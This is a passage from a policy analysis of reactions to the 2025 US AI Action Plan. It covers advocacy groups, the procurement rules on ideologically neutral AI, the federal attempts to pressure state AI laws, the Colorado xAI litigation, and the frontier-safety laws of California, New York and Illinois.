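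The signatories asked for AI policy that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". They wanted teachers, workers, health-care providers and affected communities to decide how AI is used, including whether some technologies should be used at all. The document left detailed policies to individual members. One member, the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, published its proposals in *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*. It wanted the government to separate the businesses of companies that dominate several layers of the AI industry, make dominant firms give fair access to computing power, and make it easier for customers to move their data to a competitor.

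The People's AI Action Plan is good evidence of what the groups wanted, but not of what they thought of the White House's text, which had not yet been released. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) is dated 22 July and describes the signing as "ahead of" the official release. In the launch statement, the AI Now Institute's directors said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan, which the public had not yet seen. The earlier date is easy to miss because several groups mentioned the coalition in statements issued on 23 July.

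In a letter to Trump dated 23 July, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and 142 other organisations objected to the "reported inclusion" of a provision overriding state laws, so they were still relying on press reports. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) says "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium." Demand Progress' *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025), a press release, quotes the group's corporate power director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, as saying that it was still reviewing the plan. She also accused technology companies of forcing the moratorium through "via executive order". None of Trump's three orders that day dealt with state AI laws.

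### Supporters outside industry

Free-market groups liked the plan for many of the reasons its critics disliked it. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025) praised the plan for removing "regulatory roadblocks", supporting open-source development and making what the group saw as a commitment to free speech. The group wanted Congress to write the policies into law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market organisation, said in Iyer's collection that without legislation, a future administration could easily undo many of the president's actions. The institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* commended the White House for including cybersecurity in all three pillars.

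Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of data and AI, supported the plan's focus on infrastructure, exports and fewer regulatory barriers. But she said Americans would need to see benefits such as lower energy bills, better health care and faster disaster response before they backed the effort. She therefore valued the plan's proposals to try out AI in particular sectors.

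Some supporters defended the most disputed passages. The lobbying group Alliance for the Future described the funding clause favourably, telling the White House that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be better placed to get federal support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* welcomed the edits to NIST's framework as a step towards restoring public trust and focusing on real risks. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, joined the foundation after he left government, so it is not a neutral judge of the plan.

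### The free-speech dispute over neutrality

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the most detailed constitutional case against the neutrality policy. It argued that the First Amendment protects both the people who receive information from a chatbot and the developers whose choices shape its answers. On this view, the government has no more right to dictate the ideas an AI system conveys than those in a newspaper.

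EFF conceded that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but argued that it may not use contracts to punish a company for offering other views to other customers. Kit Walsh, who directs EFF's legal work on AI, saw this danger in the plan's wording, which would limit contracts to *developers* who keep "their systems" free of bias. Under a literal reading, a company could lose its federal work because of a chatbot it sold to the public, even if it had built a compliant one for the government.

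EFF also argued that large contracts can lead a company to change its commercial products, and it feared that developers would abandon work on reducing racial and gender bias to please federal buyers. This is plausible, since building one model for everyone is cheaper than maintaining two. This influence would be harder to prove in court, because a company might make the change without any threat from an official.

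The administration's answer is in the neutrality order, which said officials should be "hesitant" to regulate how privately sold AI models work but were obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of its examples was a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. David Sacks said that contracts would set a standard of truthfulness, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). He then made the policy sound less neutral than its title by saying of the ideologies in question that "really DEI is the main one".

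The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, came out on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In it, budget director Vought (2025) applied the rules to language models that agencies buy, not to everything a vendor sells. This answers Walsh's objection to the plan's wording. Vought also restated the neutrality principle without the order's reference to DEI.

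The guidance relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its known risks, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Models do not have to reach a set score for neutrality. The law firm Crowell & Moring accordingly titled its 2025 article *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

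EFF's practical concern is better supported. Agencies may ask vendors for more information, including system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias, and any changes made to comply with rules from governments other than the federal one, which would include state AI laws. Many of these requests concern choices that also shape the public version of a model. Vought did not define "ideological dogmas", yet he told agencies to make the terms a condition of payment, so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

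Other critics thought the rules were too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning the budget office that xAI's Grok broke the neutrality order. They cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of arguments used by Holocaust deniers. Michael Kratsios had told senators that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. If the coalition's reading of the order is right, officials were enforcing it selectively, which would be a problem for free speech as well as quality control.

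Agencies then began writing the principles into contracts. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its officials to include them in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, drafted a standard clause that mentioned DEI again. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026) replied to the GSA's draft in April that nobody could define or measure ideological neutrality, and that the government could not demand it while naming particular views as unwelcome.

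The same draft would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred those systems from refusing tasks because of company policy. The groups thought this would remove safeguards. They also noted that Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That order supports their claim that the administration uses purchasing to pressure AI companies, although the dispute was not about political bias.

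GSA dropped the "lawful purposes" provision in its next draft and improved the privacy terms, as EPIC (2026) acknowledged in August. But GSA kept the neutrality requirement and added that the government could test models against its own benchmarks. A vendor that failed could lose the contract. This went further than Vought, who relied on documents, and gave officials more room to decide what neutral means.

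GSA issued a final version of the clause around the start of October, which allowed its use before the agency wrote a formal regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

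## State officials' letters, laws and court cases

The funding clause was the plan's main threat to states. Before any state could lose money, the budget office and the agencies would have to decide which programmes were "AI-related", and an agency would then have to judge whether the state's laws hampered a particular grant.

It was unclear whether broadband grants counted as AI-related funding. The Commerce Department runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Senator Cruz had used in his version of the moratorium. Officials could call BEAD AI-related because people reach AI services over the internet, or decide that it isn't because it pays for cables. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) that a condition on "genuinely AI-related" money would be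 narrow, while one that covered broadband would be "a much larger cudgel".

If the Commerce Department did include broadband, it would have to decide whether, for example, Colorado's 2024 law on biased AI decisions in hiring and lending hindered the laying of cables. On an ordinary reading of "hinder", the law would not, but Venzke (2025), in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*, warned that an agency could stretch the word to cover civil-rights reporting duties, privacy laws or zoning rules for data centres. He pointed out that the administration had already taken money back from New York over immigration policy and from universities over student protests.

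None of the analysts interviewed for StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) could define "AI-related" funding. CDT's Travis Hall said the moratorium had at least been clear, whereas agencies could now review almost any discretionary grant by an "arbitrary standard". His colleague Eric Null expected Colorado's law to fail a federal review. Outcomes were harder to predict for narrower laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

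Government Technology's *Will Trump's AI Policies Kill Federal Support in Your State?* tried to identify which states were at risk of losing federal support. The magazine searched a legislative database for "artificial intelligence" and found 480 state laws enacted since 2003. California had 47, Texas 40 and Maryland 32, so AI legislation was not confined to Democratic states. The count is a poor measure of how burdensome the laws are, because a keyword search also finds laws that mention AI only in passing. It also leaves out governors' orders. The magazine then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the laws by theme, but published no error rate. The model put 255 laws under task forces and studies and 221 under regulation of AI companies, with many laws in more than one group.

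### The legal arguments

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but the Supreme Court requires that a state have clear notice of a condition when it accepts the money, and that the condition relate to what the money is for. Venzke argued that the clause could break both rules. Applying it to existing grants would change the terms after the state had agreed to them, and lighter AI regulation has little to do with school funding or rural broadband. He also objected, in Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations*, that the president was acting beyond any statute Congress had passed.

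Counting more programmes as AI-related would therefore let the administration put more pressure on states, but it would also improve their chances in court. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thought conditions on new money for data centres or power plants would probably survive a challenge.

The plan's proposed FCC review had a weaker legal basis. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over telephone lines, radio signals and cable television, and no precedent gives it direct power over AI. Some courts have ruled that a federal policy of leaving a service unregulated overrides state rules, but Venzke noted that those services, such as telephone calls over the internet, were inseparable from ones the FCC does regulate. Goodman could imagine the FCC challenging state rules on labelling AI in broadcast election advertisements, but she expected little to come of the idea.

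Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, defended the clause in *The AI Blueprint States Can't Afford to Ignore* (2025). Loesel cited a precedent from the 1980s, when the federal government used highway money to make states raise the drinking age. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* in 1987, so the federal government can sometimes use grants to get states to pass laws that it might not be able to impose directly.

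But Congress wrote the drinking-age condition into a statute. Every state knew what age it had to set and what share of its highway money it would lose otherwise, and the Court accepted that drinking ages affect road safety. The funding clause was not based on a statute, did not specify which laws a state had to avoid, and set no limit on how much funding a state could lose. Loesel acknowledged that the amount of AI-related funding was unspecified. His comparison fits Cruz's version of the moratorium better than it fits the funding clause.

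### Little response to the plan itself

State officials said little about the plan in July and August 2025. Iyer's collection of reactions includes none from a state official. The White House list of endorsements has no governor, attorney general or state legislator, although the press office had good reason to include one. The closest thing to a welcome from the states came from Loesel's colleague Edward Longe, who does not hold state office. He called the plan a "blueprint state lawmakers should follow immediately".

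Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, also appears to have made no statement on the plan in those months. His office's press release *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) dates from 17 June, five weeks before the plan, and attacks the budget bill that contained the moratorium. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked legislators to revise or delay his state's AI law, a request that suited the White House but did not endorse the plan.

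The governors' silence doesn't show that they accepted the funding clause. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium only weeks earlier, and the plan had not yet cost any state money. But they may have viewed the clause differently from the moratorium, because it was a looser threat aimed at particular grants.

### The attorneys general and the December 2025 order

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again looking for a way to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered using the annual defence bill. More than 200 state legislators wrote to oppose this proposal, according to CalMatters. A draft executive order against state laws was also circulating.

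On 25 November the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general about a federal moratorium, not the plan. The signatories represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included Republicans from Louisiana, South Carolina and Utah. They defended state laws against deepfakes, scam calls and rent-setting algorithms. They opposed a blanket ban but asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules. The attorneys general of Colorado, Florida and Texas did not sign, but that is weak evidence that they supported preemption, since Colorado's was soon defending his state's law in court.

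Congress did not pass the moratorium, and Trump signed the December 2025 order, Executive Order 14365, on the 11th of that month. The order gave agencies much more specific instructions than the plan had:

- The attorney general was to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States with onerous laws would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money not needed for building networks.
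- Agencies could attach conditions to other discretionary grants, but a state could still qualify by agreeing not to enforce the disputed laws during the grant.
- The FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC was to explain how existing consumer law applied to them.

The order's proposals for legislation exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The order singled out Colorado's law as an example of states pushing companies to build ideological bias into their models.

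The broadband condition applied to non-deployment funds and would not directly affect construction money, so it was narrower than many reports implied. CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* reported that up to $1.8 billion of California's broadband money was at stake, but much of that was already committed to projects that would connect homes. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* mentioned $1.27 billion for Texas, which was also deployment money. The condition also shared the plan's main legal weakness, because Congress had created BEAD without any condition about AI laws.

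Democratic officials reacted angrily to Trump's AI executive order. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the frontier-safety law SB 53, said "we will see them in court" if the administration enforced it, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more careful, although his office had already sued the administration 49 times that year. He told reporters "we don't sue until there's action that we can take", according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. Three leaders of the Connecticut Senate Democrats condemned the order in the caucus's statement, *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025). One of them, James Maroney, was preparing a bill on transparency and chatbots and said the order "doesn't change my plans", according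 to Pluribus News' *States push back on Trump AI executive order* (2025).

Some Republicans objected too. Ohio state senator Louis Blessing called the order unconstitutional and introduced a resolution against it with a Democratic colleague, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's artificial intelligence order gets bipartisan pushback in Ohio*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, went ahead with an AI "Bill of Rights" covering parental controls, privacy and data centres. His best-known complaint came before the order, when he said Congress wanted to block state rules without a coherent substitute. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had also called for a different approach before Trump signed the order.

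The order may have had more effect in Texas. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, described disappointment there, since the state had passed its own AI law. But he said legislators wanted to "pause and wait" to see what happened. The legislature was not due to meet in 2026, so the lack of new Texas laws that year is not good evidence that the order deterred anyone.

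### The White House memo on Utah

Early in 2026, the White House tried to stop an AI safety bill in Utah, a Republican state. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of large frontier models to publish safety and child-protection plans, assess risks, report certain safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. After a state House committee approved the bill, the White House sent a one-page memo calling it "unfixable" and saying it was "categorically opposed". The memo gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call.

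Fiefia had already used TikTok to criticise the December 2025 order, saying that a national framework should come through Congress and that states should be able to protect people until then. The memo helps show what the administration meant by a burdensome law. HB 286 relied heavily on disclosure, usually one of the lighter forms of regulation, and part of it concerned children, although the order had promised to let states protect them. The memo also shows that the administration could pressure a legislature without using the funding clause or going to court.

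### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Developers and the organisations using the systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined discrimination by its effects, so a company could be liable even if no one intended its system to disadvantage a protected group. It exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Texas law, by contrast, bans AI developed with intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent.

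xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. It made six constitutional claims, including that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, and the judge admitted it the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The quick admission says nothing about the strength of the case. Federal law lets the government join any equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, and Colorado did not object.

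The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said that a company required to prevent unequal outcomes will end up adjusting its system by race and sex, so the state was requiring the kind of discrimination it claimed to forbid. It added that the law's exemption for diversity made this worse. The argument depends on whether "reasonable care" obliges companies to equalise results, or whether they could comply by testing their systems and removing irrelevant factors.

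The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI law was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the December 2025 order to have a state AI law struck down, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's press statement did not mention the new task force and that its complaint did not discuss effects on interstate commerce. Even a federal victory would therefore not establish that a patchwork of state AI laws is unconstitutional, or that agencies may withhold grants because of such a patchwork.

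On 27 April, the court put enforcement on hold at the request of all three parties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or taking other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

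Colorado replaced the law less than three weeks later. Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires notices and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. The federal complaint had centred on the old law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the new law drops, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

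The lawsuit may have added urgency to this retreat, but Colorado had been trying to revise the law since 2024, and there was already strong support in the state for a narrower one. Polis wanted changes before the plan came out, and a working group was negotiating them before Trump signed the December 2025 order. Loren Furman, who represented business in those talks, said early in 2026 that she had not seen much attention paid to the order. When Polis signed the replacement, Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and one of its sponsors, said of the old law, "It was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

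As of 16 November, the docket showed that xAI had not requested an injunction and the court had not ruled on the constitutional claims. Colorado's new law could therefore be in effect at the start of 2027 without the state's attorney general having the power to enforce it.

In August, the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This support is harder to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

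### Laws for frontier developers

While Colorado narrowed its law, three other large Democratic states adopted rules aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the plan. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, days after Trump's order. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and it became law in July 2026.

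| State law | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Adopt protocols against catastrophes, undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

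The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the audit date. The audits matter because the laws otherwise rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety policies, but this will not show whether the policies are good enough.

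These laws are better evidence of state officials' views than angry statements, because the governors signed them knowing that Washington objected to such rules. But the laws are only partly a reply to the plan. Newsom had published expert advice on regulating AI before the plan came out, and New York legislators were working on the RAISE Act before the order. When a reporter asked Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of the Illinois bill, about Trump's threat, she said "we're pretty independent", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

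Newsom also used California's purchasing power. His 2026 order calls for companies seeking state contracts to explain their policies on model bias, illegal content and civil rights, and lets California separate its approval of vendors from the federal government's. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) interpreted the second provision as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company selling to both governments may have to explain to California how it limits bias and assure federal agencies that its models are ideologically neutral.

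### The position in late 2026

No state is publicly known to have lost money over its AI laws. The Associated Press found in June that the White House had given no sign of withholding funds, and no later report shows that it has. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for listing onerous laws. Jenner & Block noted after the Colorado intervention that the list was still unpublished, which left the broadband condition with no official set of laws to apply to. The Associated Press also reported no sign that the administration had gone to court under the order, which is true only if joining xAI's suit does not count.

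In July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the proposal singled out, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Only a court can settle that question, and a policy statement does not repeal state laws in the meantime.

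Congress could give the administration the authority it lacks, but had not done so by early December 2026. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leading members of both parties attacked it.

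Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, state purchasing, or rules for organisations that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A law like Colorado's might therefore largely survive, but the California, New York and Illinois laws cover the subjects that the bill would reserve for the federal government.

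On 19 November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter ones. This would protect much more of the three frontier laws, but someone would have to decide which rule is stricter when, for example, one law requires faster incident reports and another requires audits. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That improves the proposal's chances of passing, but Trump could still veto it.
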